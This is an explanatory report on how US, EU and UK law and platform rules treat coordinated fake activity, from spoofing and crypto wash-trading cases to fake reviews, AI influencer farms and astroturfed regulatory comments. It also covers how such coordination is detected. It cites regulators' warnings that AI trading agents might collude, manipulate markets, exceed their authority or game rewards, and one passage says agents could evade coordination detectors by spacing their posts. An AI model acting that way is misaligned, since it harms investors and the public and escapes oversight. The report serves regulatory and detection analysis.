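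Rule 10b-5, the general antifraud rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), covers deception connected with buying or selling a security. One part bans false statements and misleading half-truths about important facts, and two others ban fraudulent schemes and practices, so a trader can break the rule without saying anything. In a passage quoted by Law.co, the Supreme Court gave wash sales, matched orders and rigged prices as typical examples of manipulation, and treated intent to mislead investors as part of its definition.

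Rule 10b-5 requires scienter, so negligence isn't enough to violate it. Negligence can be enough under part of section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers fraud in the offer or sale of securities. The difference could matter for an operator whose agents create misleading activity that the operator didn't intend but should have prevented.

**Spoofing** means placing orders with the intent to cancel them before anyone can accept them. Suppose a trader wants to buy 10 oil contracts cheaply and offers 500 for sale slightly above the current price. Other traders see what looks like a large supply and lower their prices. The trader buys 10 contracts and immediately cancels the offer to sell 500.

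Congress explicitly banned spoofing in futures markets in 2010 by amending the Commodity Exchange Act. Traders often cancel orders for honest reasons, so whether an order counts as spoofing depends on what the trader intended when placing it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates these markets, said in 2013 that recklessness isn't enough. Prosecutors can still use the way a trader's software works as evidence of intent, and such evidence helped convict the trader Michael Coscia in 2015. In 2020, JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million to settle US cases over spoofing in metals and Treasury markets.

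For stocks, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates US brokers under SEC supervision, describes the practice through facts. Its rule, FINRA's *5210. Publication of Transactions and Quotations*, covers a frequent pattern in which a party:

1. enters several orders at various prices on one side of the market,
2. sees supply and demand change,
3. trades on the other side, and
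4. cancels the first set of orders.

The pattern can count even if the events happen in a different order or on several exchanges. Brokers may not carry it out, alone or in concert with others, or help others do so. Splitting the misleading orders and the profitable trade between two agents would therefore be a weak defense.

### The EU's Market Abuse Regulation

EU law first defines manipulation by the effect of a trade. Under Article 12 of the consolidated Market Abuse Regulation (European Union, 2024), a trade, order or other behavior is manipulation if it gives false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price, keeps the price at an abnormal or artificial level, or is likely to do either.

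The regulator doesn't have to prove that the trader meant to mislead anyone. Under that wording, the 20 trades between agents A and B could be manipulation even if the owner gave both agents honest instructions and never checked on them again. To use the exception, the owner would have to show that the trades had legitimate reasons and followed an "accepted market practice", which a national regulator must have approved for that market.

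The regulation lists a trade without a change in beneficial ownership as a warning sign, though not as proof by itself. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2016) describes these warning signs in more detail. Its description of wash trades includes trades between parties acting in concert or collusion, so it also covers some of what US law calls matched orders.

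Article 12's ban on market cornering covers "persons acting in collaboration" who gain a dominant position over supply or demand and thereby fix prices or create other unfair conditions. The regulation doesn't define collaboration, but a person must be a human being or a legal entity such as a company. Five agents that belong to one company therefore count as one person. If they belong to five companies, a regulator has to show that the companies collaborated.

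A chat message in which five traders agree to buy would be good evidence of collaboration. Collaboration would be harder to prove if the agents learned to act together on their own, as trading algorithms have done in simulated markets. But each company could still be responsible for its own agent's misleading trades, because the general ban on false signals requires neither collaboration nor intent.

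Article 12 also names algorithmic and high-frequency trading. Placing, changing or canceling orders is manipulation if it sends a false signal, fixes an artificial price or deceives the market by doing any of the following:

- disrupting or delaying the exchange's trading system
- making genuine orders harder to identify, for instance by flooding the order book, the exchange's list of open offers
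- creating a misleading signal about supply, demand or price, especially by starting or worsening a trend

A fleet of agents could cause any of these effects without a false identity. The ban on flooding the order book resembles platforms' rules against spam, since in both cases a flood of automated activity makes it harder to see what real people want.

### When one firm's algorithms trade with each other

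A large trading firm may run hundreds of algorithms. One may constantly offer to buy and sell a stock to earn the difference between the two prices, while another buys the same stock because it predicts the price will rise. If both use the firm's own money, one may buy from the other without anyone planning it, and the trade does not change beneficial ownership.

FINRA calls these accidental trades self-trades. Under supplementary material .02 to Rule 5210, they are "generally" bona fide, meaning genuine. The firm must still have procedures "reasonably designed" to review its trading for patterns of self-trades and prevent them when the orders come from any of the following:

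- a single algorithm
- a single trading desk
- related algorithms or desks

Self-trades between unrelated algorithms, or between separate and distinct strategies, are generally genuine. FINRA presumes that algorithms are related if they belong to the smallest unit of the firm that has its own effective internal controls. If one supervisor and one set of risk limits cover six algorithms, FINRA would probably presume that all six are related. Algorithms on separate desks with separate strategies and controls are more likely to count as unrelated.

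FINRA's first draft was stricter. According to an SEC order of December 2013, the draft called such trades "wash sales" and treated them as generally not genuine, even without a manipulative motive. It already exempted trades between unrelated algorithms from that label. The SEC approved an amended rule on May 1, 2014, and FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 14-28* (2014) set the rule's effective date as August 25.

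The exemption makes sense because each algorithm makes a genuine offer that anyone in the market can accept. The report of the trade exaggerates demand slightly, since the firm's total holding hasn't changed, but the firm gains nothing from the accidental trade. Repeated trades between a firm's own algorithms are more suspicious. If two related algorithms account for half of a stock's daily volume by trading with each other, those trades mislead investors whether or not anyone at the firm intended it.

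Of the five bodies of rules, FINRA's treatment of self-trades comes closest to a rule for honestly run fleets of agents. FINRA accepts that a firm will run many algorithms that sometimes interact, but makes the firm responsible for knowing which of them are related and for watching what they do together. By contrast, Meta's policy on coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) requires common control, X limits how many accounts one user may run, and TikTok bans running accounts in bulk by automation.

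The rule predates modern AI agents and doesn't define "related", which leaves unclear whether two desks' agents are related if they have different instructions but run on the same AI model. The desks' separate strategies and controls suggest the agents are unrelated, but the shared model might lead them to react to the same news in the same way. Sharing a model wouldn't trigger FINRA's presumption, which depends on how a firm organizes its supervision, but the agents could still be related on other grounds.

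The rule binds only brokers that belong to FINRA, so it doesn't require an ordinary investor who runs two agents to monitor them. It also doesn't protect the owner in the worked example, because that owner's agents were trading with each other deliberately.

### How regulators trace trades to their owners

A stock trader can hide from other investors much more easily than from regulators, because brokers must check who their customers are. Several other rules help regulators, and sometimes the public, link accounts that have the same owner or whose owners are working together.

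Under section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act, anyone who acquires more than 5 percent of a class of a public company's voting shares must generally file a public report. Investors who act as a group to buy, hold or sell the shares count as one person, so their holdings are added together.

In October 2023 the SEC shortened the usual deadline for the report from ten calendar days to five business days. It also considered a rule defining a group but issued guidance instead. Whether investors form a group depends on all the facts, and they don't need an express agreement. Shareholders who merely exchange views about a company don't form a group. A large investor may form a group with others if it tells them about its coming 5 percent report to get them to buy shares, and they buy them.

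If ten agents each buy 0.6 percent of a company, whether anyone must file depends on the agents' owners. A single owner holds 6 percent and must file even without the group rule. Ten owners who agreed to buy together are a group and must also report 6 percent. If the ten owners have never communicated and their agents all reacted to the same earnings report, nobody has to file. The trades look the same in each case, so investigators need evidence about the owners.

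**Large trader identifiers.** Under an SEC rule adopted in 2011, a person whose trading in US-listed stocks and options reaches 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month, must register as a large trader. The SEC assigns an identification number, which the trader must give to its brokers. The totals include every account over which the trader has investment discretion, so dividing the orders among many agents doesn't avoid the rule. The SEC keeps the filings confidential, so its investigators can use the numbers but other investors can't.

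**Algorithm flags.** MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer automatically decides such matters as whether to place an order, when, and at what price, with little or no human involvement. An AI agent that picks its own trades easily fits this definition. The law requires exchanges to make their members flag each order an algorithm generates, identify the algorithm, and name the person who initiated the order.

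MiFID II and its detailed rules also require investment firms to:

- test algorithms before using them, and deploy them in a controlled way
- tell regulators that they trade algorithmically
- monitor their own trading for signs of manipulation
- be able to cancel all open orders at once
- review their algorithms and controls every year

A regulator investigating unusual trading could use the flags to tell whether ten algorithms belong to one firm or to ten different firms, but the public can't see the flags. X requires a bot to name its operator in its bio, where readers can see it, but X can't verify most operators as thoroughly as a broker verifies its customers.

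### Bots that faked the market for crypto tokens

On some crypto exchanges, software matches the orders, and traders use wallets that need not carry a name. Anyone can see every trade, but not whether fifty wallets have the same owner.

In October 2024, US prosecutors in Boston announced charges against 18 people and companies, including four firms that called themselves market makers. Genuine market makers continuously offer to buy and sell so that others can trade easily. According to the IRS's *Eighteen individuals and entities charged in international operation* (2024), these firms wash-traded tokens for paying clients, which allegedly drew in investors and raised prices before the clients sold. Authorities seized more than $25 million in cryptocurrency and shut down bots that had wash-traded millions of dollars' worth of about 60 tokens.

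The FBI created a token, NexFundAI, and waited for market makers to offer their services. One was CLS Global, registered in the United Arab Emirates. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm Sentenced for Cryptocurrency "Wash Trading"*, an employee explained on a video call that the company's algorithm "basically does self-trades" from several wallets, so that "it looks like organic buying and selling". The company's proposal pictured a dashboard that divided the total volume into "CLS volume" and "external volume", so the client could see how much of the trading was fake while investors would see only the total.

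CLS Global pleaded guilty to wire fraud and to conspiracy to commit market manipulation and wire fraud. The court ordered it to pay $428,059 and barred it from US crypto markets during three years of probation. Another firm, Gotbit, forfeited about $23 million and must dissolve. Its founder, Aleksei Andriunin, received eight months in prison. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cryptocurrency Financial Services Firm “Gotbit” and Founder Sentenced for Market Manipulation* describes how Gotbit told prospective clients that it used multiple accounts to avoid detection on the public record of trades.

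The SEC brought parallel civil cases, including *ZM Quant Investment Ltd., Baijun Ou a/k/a Eric Ou, and Ruiqi Lau* (2024), which alleged that a third firm's bot at times generated "quadrillions of transactions" and billions of dollars of artificial volume each day. The first figure probably refers to tokens, not trades, because otherwise the average trade would be worth a tiny fraction of a cent. The SEC relied on section 9(a)(2) and Rule 10b-5, not the wash-sale ban in section 9(a)(1). Section 9(a)(2) suits these facts because the alleged aim was to induce others to buy.

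Federal civil enforcement has since weakened. The SEC dropped cases against five defendants in the spring of 2026, as Corso (2026), in *SEC Walks Away From Five Crypto Wash Trading Cases*, reported. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for March 2026* (2026) linked the dismissals to a wider retreat from crypto cases that the SEC had begun under the Biden administration. It included CLS Global and Gotbit in its list, but the SEC's own releases show different outcomes for the two companies:

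- A court entered a judgment against CLS Global in April 2025 with a $425,000 penalty, which the company could offset against what it paid in the criminal case (SEC's *CLS Global FZC LLC* (2025)).
- The SEC filed a proposed settlement with Gotbit in July 2026 and dropped its claims against one of the firm's directors (SEC's *Gotbit Consulting LLC a/k/a Gotbit Hedge Fund and Fedor Kedrov* (2026)).

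In another wash-trading case, against the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun and related companies, the SEC originally alleged offenses that require scienter. Under a settlement proposed in March 2026, one of the companies would pay $10 million for a violation that requires only negligence. The defendants neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

IRS's *Ten foreign nationals charged in an international operation targeting cryptocurrency market manipulation* (2026) reported in March that federal grand juries in California had indicted ten executives and employees of four firms after another undercover operation. Prosecutors charged them with wire fraud and conspiracy to commit wire fraud. Neither charge depends on whether a token is legally a security. The indictments describe wash trading as one trader, or several working together, acting as both buyer and seller. That description covers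 AI agents with the same owner and agents whose owners have agreed to work together.

None of these firms needed advanced AI, because simple software could pass tokens between wallets. The cases don't show that regulators can detect such schemes from trading data alone. The evidence against CLS Global came largely from an employee who told undercover agents how the scheme worked and that it was "very hard to track."

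### Coordinated stock promotion on social media

Some manipulators mostly fake the discussion around a stock rather than its trading volume. In a pump-and-dump scheme, they buy a security, promote it with misleading claims and sell once other buyers have pushed up the price.

In the best-known recent US prosecution over stock promotion on social media, eight promoters allegedly made $114 million from the scheme. Bloomberg Tax's *Fraud Enforcement at Stake in Influencers’ Pump-and-Dump Appeal* reports that the defendants, including Edward Constantinescu and Perry Matlock, together had nearly 2 million followers and co-founded a Discord forum with over 250,000 members. According to prosecutors, they implied that they were holding shares because they expected gains, while they were selling or planning to sell.

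A trial judge dismissed the indictment in March 2024, reasoning that the followers had lost only information, not money or property. An appeals court reversed the dismissal in October 2025. Engelhardt (2025), in *United States of America versus Edward Constantinescu*, explained that the indictment alleges a scheme to get followers to part with money by lying to them, which is fraud even if they received shares worth what they paid. One defendant had pleaded guilty. The others still deny the charges and had no trial date as of April 2026.

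In *Case Status*, published on a personal website, Matlock argues that the posts were opinions and statements about the speaker's own trading, not false claims about any company. The appeals court didn't decide whether particular posts were false or important enough to count as fraud. If Matlock's argument succeeds, US prosecutors will find it harder to act against someone who recommends a stock while secretly selling it.

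Under Article 12(2)(d) of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, a trader commits manipulation by taking a position in a stock, voicing an opinion about it in the media and profiting from the effect on the price without properly disclosing the conflict of interest. The opinion doesn't have to be false. If a company's agents honestly praised a stock the company held, and the company then sold at a profit without disclosing its position, it could break this rule even if every agent carried an AI label.

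Securities law and platform policy also diverge in the Constantinescu case, because the promoters used their own well-known accounts and Meta's CIB definition would fit them poorly. Other cases do involve false identities. The U.S. Department of Justice said that people in China had posed on social media as US-based investment advisers to promote shares in China Liberal Education Holdings between November 2024 and February 2025. Prosecutors indicted seven people, and the government seized about $214 million. The Department's *U.S. Attorney Announces Recovery Of $19.5 Million For Victims* (2026) reports that prosecutors in New York sought the forfeiture of more than $19.5 million in cash and stock from similar China-based schemes in June 2026.

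An AI agent could run many such adviser personas at once and keep up a private conversation with each victim. The false identities would help prove fraud, but a real adviser who made the same false promises under a real name could also be guilty.

Paid promoters face a separate duty under section 17(b) of the Securities Act. Anyone whom a company pays to publicize its securities must disclose the payment and the amount, even if the praise is sincere. In 2022, Kim Kardashian agreed to pay $1.26 million to settle SEC charges of failing to disclose a $250,000 fee for a crypto promotion. An agency that used many AI agents to promote a stock for a fee would have the same duty, and disclosing that the posts were AI-generated wouldn't satisfy it.

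### What regulators have said about AI trading agents

Financial regulators have mostly applied existing rules to AI trading. CFTC staff told firms in December 2024 that their legal duties remained the same whether or not they used AI. But regulators have also begun to describe manipulation that no human chose.

In February 2025, Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described a hypothetical future in which AI agents told to maximize profit settle on coordinated market manipulation, which could inflate bubbles and cause crashes. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that a firm's AI might collude or manipulate a market without the firm's managers intending or knowing about it. The committee also said a model might learn that it profits from market stress and act to make stress more likely.

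The US bans on wash sales and spoofing would be hard to apply to such a model because they depend on a person's purpose or intent. The EU's ban on misleading signals would be easier to apply because the firm would be responsible for the effect of the trades. Both warnings described possible risks, not cases that had occurred.

In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA warned brokers that AI agents might act without human approval, exceed the authority a user meant to give them, or follow a badly designed reward in ways that harm investors or markets. It also noted that long chains of automated decisions can be hard to trace or explain. It suggested that firms consider limiting what agents can do, deciding where a human must approve an action, and keeping records of agents' actions and decisions. Those records would make it easier for a firm to show whether two of its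 agents had traded with each other by accident.

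## Which rules apply when a business runs the fake voices?

TikTok's policy on influence operations doesn't cover a restaurant that has fifty accounts pose as diners, but consumer law does. The US, the EU and the UK all ban fake reviews, even when they come from a single account rather than a network.

### The US rule on reviews and testimonials

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has long had power over deceptive business practices. Since October 2024 it has also been able to seek fines under its *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024). The rule defines a consumer review as an evaluation on a site or page set up for reviews, even if it is only a star rating. It defines a consumer testimonial as a promotional message, published anywhere, that people are likely to take for a customer's own opinion or experience.

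A business may not write, create or sell either one if it misrepresents any of the following:

- that the reviewer exists
- that the reviewer used the product
- what happened when they used it

The rule doesn't mention AI, but it fits AI agents easily. If a hotel chain has an agent post a review describing a pleasant stay, the chain misrepresents both the guest and the visit, since the agent never stayed there. The same story on Reddit wouldn't be a review, because the FTC doesn't regard Reddit as a place set up for reviews, but it could still be a testimonial. The FTC's example of a testimonial there is a post that an advertiser has paid for, and a post by the advertiser's own agent is at least as promotional.

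The FTC's first draft of the rule banned reviews by someone who "does not exist". The agency narrowed it to material misrepresentations after realizing that the draft could also ban virtual influencers, computer-generated characters who promote products. FTC staff have since taken the same view of the AI avatars that TikTok offers advertisers. An avatar can present a real customer's account, but passing off an invented account as a customer's would break the rule.

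The rule also covers real people who hide their ties to a business. Officers and managers may not review their own company without disclosing their role. A business may not spread testimonials from its employees or "agents" that leave out the connection if it should have known about it. "Agents" here means people, such as the staff of an advertising firm.

A business also may not present a review site it controls as independent. This ban resembles the ownership clause that Meta deleted but is narrower. A company that secretly runs forty sites breaks the FTC's rule only if the sites offer supposedly independent opinions on a category that includes its own products.

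FTC staff warned that insider reviews could be deceptive even with proper disclosures if they noticeably raise a product's average rating, because some shoppers see only the stars. By the same reasoning, many AI agents that each leave five stars could mislead people even if every agent is truthfully labeled.

### Fake followers, knowledge and fines

A separate ban covers fake "indicators of social media influence", such as followers, likes, views and comments. They are fake if they come from bots, hijacked accounts or accounts with no real person behind them. Nobody may sell them to people who could use them to exaggerate their own importance for a commercial purpose, or "purchase or procure" them for that use. The ban applies only if the seller or buyer knew, or should have known, that the indicators were fake.

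The FTC explained that "procure" has its ordinary meaning, to obtain. A company whose fifty agents like its posts may therefore break this rule even if it pays nobody, though platform bans on bought engagement might not apply. Labeling each agent as AI may not help, because the definition covers anything bots generate. The FTC limited the ban to numbers the public can see, leaving out hidden signals that affect only a platform's ranking system.

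A business that buys fake reviews is liable if it knew or should have known they were false. A business that writes them is liable even without that knowledge, though courts can impose fines only for knowing violations. As of the FTC's *Warning Letter* (December 2025), the maximum fine was $53,088 per violation. If each of 500 fake reviews counted as one violation, the maximum would be about $26.5 million, but courts decide how to count violations and can set far lower fines. Ordinary consumers aren't liable for what they post, and a site that merely hosts reviews isn't liable for them.

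The FTC's Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, not the rule, cover an influencer who really used a product but hides being paid. A promoter must clearly disclose any connection with the seller that the audience wouldn't expect and that might affect how much weight people give the endorsement. The 2023 revision also extended the guides to endorsers who only appear to be people. The guides explain how the FTC interprets the general ban on deception, so ignoring them doesn't automatically lead to a fine.

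### Devumi, Rytr and the cases since 2024

Before the ban on fake followers, regulators acted against Devumi, a company that sold Twitter followers, YouTube views and similar numbers. In 2018, the New York Times reported that Devumi had supplied customers with more than 200 million Twitter followers using at least 3.5 million automated accounts, some of which copied the names and photos of real people. New York's attorney general settled with Devumi in January 2019. That October, the FTC brought its first case over fake indicators of influence, in which it counted more than 58,000 orders for Twitter followers. The company's owner agreed to a $2.5 million judgment, of which he had to pay $250,000.

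Devumi's customers misled the public, so the FTC accused the company of giving them the means to do it. The FTC later used the same theory against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce detailed reviews from little input. In December 2024, it banned Rytr from offering review writing.

The agency has since canceled that ban. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* recognizes three situations in which a supplier can be liable for a customer's deception:

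- The supplier provides the deceptive material itself.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to deceive.

Some Rytr users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the FTC's complaint hadn't alleged that any were published. The evidence was not the only reason for the reversal. The FTC's new order also called the ban a burden on AI innovation, and the White House had asked the agency to review its past orders for such burdens. Makers of writing software with honest uses now seem fairly safe in the US, but a company that runs the fake accounts itself can't point to honest uses as a defense.

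Enforcement against businesses that use fake reviews has increased, though published accounts of the cases don't mention AI. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* describes ten warning letters in December 2025, a settlement with the supplement seller TruHeight, and a complaint filed in May 2026 against Premium Home Service. That company allegedly posed as many local repair businesses, with invented addresses near each customer, although it employed no technicians. Its staff and their relatives allegedly wrote five-star reviews, and the company allegedly bought others. The government challenged the false local presence under the general ban on deception because the review rule doesn't cover where a business is based.

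In October, a court temporarily halted Digital Forensics Corporation, which sold help to victims of sextortion, meaning blackmail over intimate images. The FTC (2026) brought the case, and its allegations include deceptive review practices, according to Newsroom America's *FTC Sues Digital Forensics Over Alleged Sextortion Relief Scheme* (2026). In November, the fashion retailer Shein agreed to pay $100 million, according to D'Innocenzio's *Shein to pay $100 million to settle Federal Trade Commission allegations* (2026). The FTC accused Shein of misleading shoppers about its reviews, shipping times and where its cotton came from, so we can't tell from the sum what fake reviews alone would cost. Shein did not admit liability.

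### The EU and UK bans

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has a blacklist of practices that are unfair in all circumstances, so a regulator doesn't have to show that anyone was misled. Falsely posing as a consumer has been on the list since 2005. Amendments that took effect in May 2022 added submitting or commissioning false consumer reviews or endorsements to promote products. They also banned misrepresenting "social endorsements", for which the recitals give likes as an example.

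If a hotel chain's AI agent poses as a satisfied guest, the chain is posing as a consumer and submitting a false review. The chain does neither if the agent answers questions under the hotel's name. The directive also binds anyone acting on a business's behalf, including a marketing agency.

The 2022 amendments also forbid sellers from claiming that their reviews come from real customers unless the sellers take reasonable steps to check. Shortly before the change, the European Commission and national authorities examined 223 websites and couldn't confirm that 144 of them were doing enough to ensure that reviews were authentic. They assessed the sites' checks, not how many reviews were fake.

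In the UK, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has banned fake reviews since April 2025. A review is fake if it purports to be based on a person's genuine experience but isn't. This covers a restaurant that has an AI agent invent a diner's account of a meal, but not a diner who has a chatbot tidy up an honest one. The Act also bans reviews that conceal an incentive and requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against fake ones. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover without going to court.

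UK law also bans offering businesses services that facilitate fake reviews. This probably goes further than current US law, since a service sold for that purpose could break the ban even without proof that a particular review had appeared. The ban is less likely to cover a general writing tool.

None of these rules depends on the operator's origin. They differ on the other four elements.

| Rule | Identity | Popularity | Common control | Intent |
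|---|---|---|---|---|
| US ban on fake reviews and testimonials | False reviewer or experience | Not needed | Not needed | None for writing them; "should have known" for buying them |
| US ban on fake followers and likes | Bots, hijacked accounts or no real person | Needed | Not needed | Knew or should have known |
| US Endorsement Guides | Hidden tie to the seller | Not needed | Not needed, though it would count as a tie | Not needed |
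| EU blacklist | Posing as a consumer, or a false review | Only for social endorsements | Not needed | For reviews, a purpose of promoting products |
| UK ban on fake reviews | No genuine experience behind the review | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

### Doublespeed's phone farm

Doublespeed, a startup backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, creates and manages AI-generated influencers for paying clients. 404 Media's *Hack Reveals the a16z-Backed Phone Farm Flooding TikTok With AI Influencers* reported that the company ran at least hundreds of accounts through a phone farm of more than 1,000 smartphones. Using real phones probably makes the accounts harder to link, because platforms look for accounts that share a device.

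The report relied on a hacker who had broken into Doublespeed's systems. He said he had told the company about the weakness on October 31, 2025, and still had access when the article appeared. The hack revealed which products the accounts were promoting, often in posts that weren't disclosed as ads. Doublespeed didn't respond to 404 Media's request for comment.

Other details are less certain. According to *a16z-Backed Startup Sells Thousands of ‘Synthetic Influencers’ to Manipulate Social Media* (2025), a post on a personal blog, the service costs $1,500 to $7,500 a month, people touch up the AI content, and Doublespeed claims not to support political work. Wilkins retold the story of the hack in *Hacker Busts Startup Running Huge Web of AI-Generated “Influencers” on Instagram*. A republished version of that article puts the number of TikTok accounts at over 400, about half of them promoting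 products.

Under US law, an undisclosed ad by one of these influencers could be deceptive under the Endorsement Guides. If the influencer also claimed to have used the product, the claim could break the 2024 rule, which carries much larger penalties. Doublespeed would be in a weaker position than Rytr because it ran the accounts as well as producing the content.

There is little evidence of how the platforms responded. According to a reader's comment below Schneier (2025), *AI Advertising Company Hacked*, when accounts were reported to TikTok, it labeled them AI-generated. That would be a mild response, since TikTok bans operating accounts in bulk by automation. The label also wouldn't tell viewers that a brand had paid for a post or that one company ran all the influencers.

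Doublespeed apparently kept operating. 404 Media's *Hacker Compromises a16z-Backed Phone Farm* describes what was at least the second break-in, in which someone tried to make the accounts post memes calling Andreessen Horowitz the "antichrist". When hundreds of voices are under common control, one intruder may also be able to take them all over.

### Fake comments on net neutrality

Consumer law protects people who buy things. It does much less when the audience for a fake crowd is a government agency.

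US federal agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before adopting it. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used this process to repeal the net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites. It received more than 22 million comments. Arbel (2021) reported that New York's attorney general, Letitia James, had found nearly 18 million of them to be fake.

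According to The Republic's *NY AG*, the industry group Broadband for America paid $4.2 million for a campaign that produced over 8.5 million of these fake comments, or about 50 cents each. The campaign hired lead generators, firms that normally collect the contact details of potential customers. They were supposed to recruit real supporters with offers such as gift cards, but nearly all of them made up people's responses. On the other side, a 19-year-old student used automated software to submit more than 7.7 million comments in favor of net neutrality under invented names.

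Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million. Next TV's *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* reports that the attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud, though they had ignored red flags. Ignoring red flags could have made them liable under a "should have known" test like the FTC's, but that test applies to fake reviews and followers, not to letters to a regulator.

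### AI-assisted comments in California

AI lets such campaigns avoid the repeated text that helps investigators find them. In 2019 Max Weiss, then a Harvard student, had a program write and submit 1,001 comments on an Idaho health insurance proposal to a federal website, more than half of all the comments received. People who later tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance. Weiss told the agency what he had done so that it could disregard the comments.

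A larger case involved the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air quality for more than 17 million people around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board considered rules to phase out gas-powered appliances and received more than 20,000 comments opposing them. A Los Angeles Times investigation, carried by Government Technology, traced the comments to CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for "grassroots advocacy". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign. According to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, the consultant who hired CiviClick had industry ties.

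The board rejected the rules 7 to 5, so one changed vote would have produced a tie. Planning Magazine concluded that the emails had swayed the decision. They may have, but board members could have opposed the rules for other reasons.

District staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, and at least three said they hadn't written the message or didn't know about it, according to a campaigners' press release in CleanTechnica's *Advocates Call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to Investigate* (2026). The denials suggest that some of the 20,000 comments were false, but three are too few to show how many. The campaigners also said nobody knew who had paid for the effort. CleanTechnica's *California Lawmakers Urge Attorney General to Investigate AI Astroturf Campaign* (2026) reported that state lawmakers asked for an official investigation in March 2026.

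### Why the organizer can stay unnamed

The funder of a comment campaign can usually remain hidden because few rules require anyone to name it. The federal law on rulemaking lets the public comment but doesn't make commenters disclose who wrote their letter or paid for the campaign. The Lobbying Disclosure Act covers people paid to contact officials directly, so a firm that gets other people to write doesn't have to register for that work. The Act also exempts written comments filed in a public proceeding. In 2007, the Senate struck out a proposal to make paid grassroots firms register. Some states, including Washington, require sponsors of large grassroots campaigns to report their spending.

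Courts have also been reluctant to punish disguised advocacy. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), railroads had campaigned against truckers with material they paid for but presented as the views of independent citizens and civic groups. The Supreme Court found the tactic unethical but held that antitrust law did not forbid it, partly to protect the right to petition the government. Other laws can still apply. New York could act against the lead generators because they had faked people's consent, which was fraud regardless of what the comments were about.

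Organizers have a good defense when the people are real. Unions, churches and environmental groups have long given their members letters to sign, and a person who sends a letter someone else wrote may fully agree with it. AI could make this fairer by helping people who have little time or aren't confident writers. Agencies are also supposed to judge comments by their arguments rather than their number, so a large campaign shouldn't win by size alone.

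The defense depends on each named person having agreed to the message. Even if everyone agreed and nobody was impersonated, AI can give officials a false impression of how spontaneous the support is. Staff can recognize 20,000 copies of a form letter as one campaign and treat them that way. If software words each letter differently, the same 20,000 people may appear to have written independently. Officials also can't tell from the text whether the senders consented. In the South Coast case, the doubts about consent came from asking the people named.

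## Can AI agents coordinate without being told to?

Emergent coordination is joint behavior that arises among agents without an instruction or agreement to act together. Researchers have produced it in simulated social networks, simulated markets and teams of coding agents. There is much less evidence of it outside the laboratory, partly because the usual methods for detecting coordination can't show whether anyone planned it.

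### How researchers detect coordination

*Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (2023) explains that most methods for detecting coordination assume genuine users act independently, so their behavior should rarely match. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020) developed an early general method in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*. They looked for Twitter accounts that shared identities, images, hashtag sequences, retweets or timing, and applied the method to campaigns around US elections, the Hong Kong protests and cryptocurrency, among others.

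Mannocci and colleagues break the usual procedure into four steps:

1. Choose the accounts to study, often the most active ones.
2. Count how often each pair of accounts did the same thing, such as sharing the same link at nearly the same time.
3. Drop the pairs with few matches.
4. Search the remaining network for dense clusters.

The accounts in a cluster may never have followed or replied to one another, so the method can find networks whose members hide their connections.

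Suppose a researcher follows six accounts for a month and counts a match whenever two of them share the same link within 30 seconds, the time limit in *Disinformation Echo-Chambers on Facebook* (2023). The researcher connects any pair with at least five matches. Accounts A, B and C are invented personas run by one consultant. Accounts D, E and F belong to garden centers in three different cities whose owners have never been in contact. Each garden center has an AI agent built on the same model and told to share useful gardening news.

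| Pair | Matches | Linked? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9 | Yes |
| A and C | 7 | Yes |
| B and C | 8 | Yes |
| D and E | 6 | Yes |
| D and F | 8 | Yes |
| E and F | 7 | Yes |
| Each of the nine other pairs | 0 to 2 | No |

The researcher finds two clusters, each with all of its accounts linked to one another. The garden centers match because their agents check the same news sources on the same schedule and pick the same articles. A stricter threshold wouldn't solve the problem. If the researcher required eight matches, two of the garden centers would still look coordinated, and the link between A and C would disappear.

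Similar wording can mislead researchers in the same way. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) treats repeated, very similar text as a possible sign of central direction, but allows for outside causes such as a major news event. A popular AI model is another such cause, because businesses that give it similar instructions may get similar posts.

The choice of time limit also changes the result. In *Setting the clock*, Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026) tested limits from 10 seconds to a day on 14 datasets of known influence operations. With very short limits, the clusters dominated by known operators contained few other people, but in some campaigns such clusters hardly ever appeared. Longer limits revealed slower campaigns but also mixed the operators with ordinary users who had reposted the same content. The test covered only reposts, but it suggests that AI agents could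 easily evade detection by waiting an hour between posts, which takes software almost no effort.

Mannocci and colleagues point out that researchers also have no agreed baseline for how much similarity to expect among independent users. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* called the similarity threshold in one earlier study arbitrary. AI makes a baseline harder to set, because independent users may become more alike as more of them rely on the same few models.

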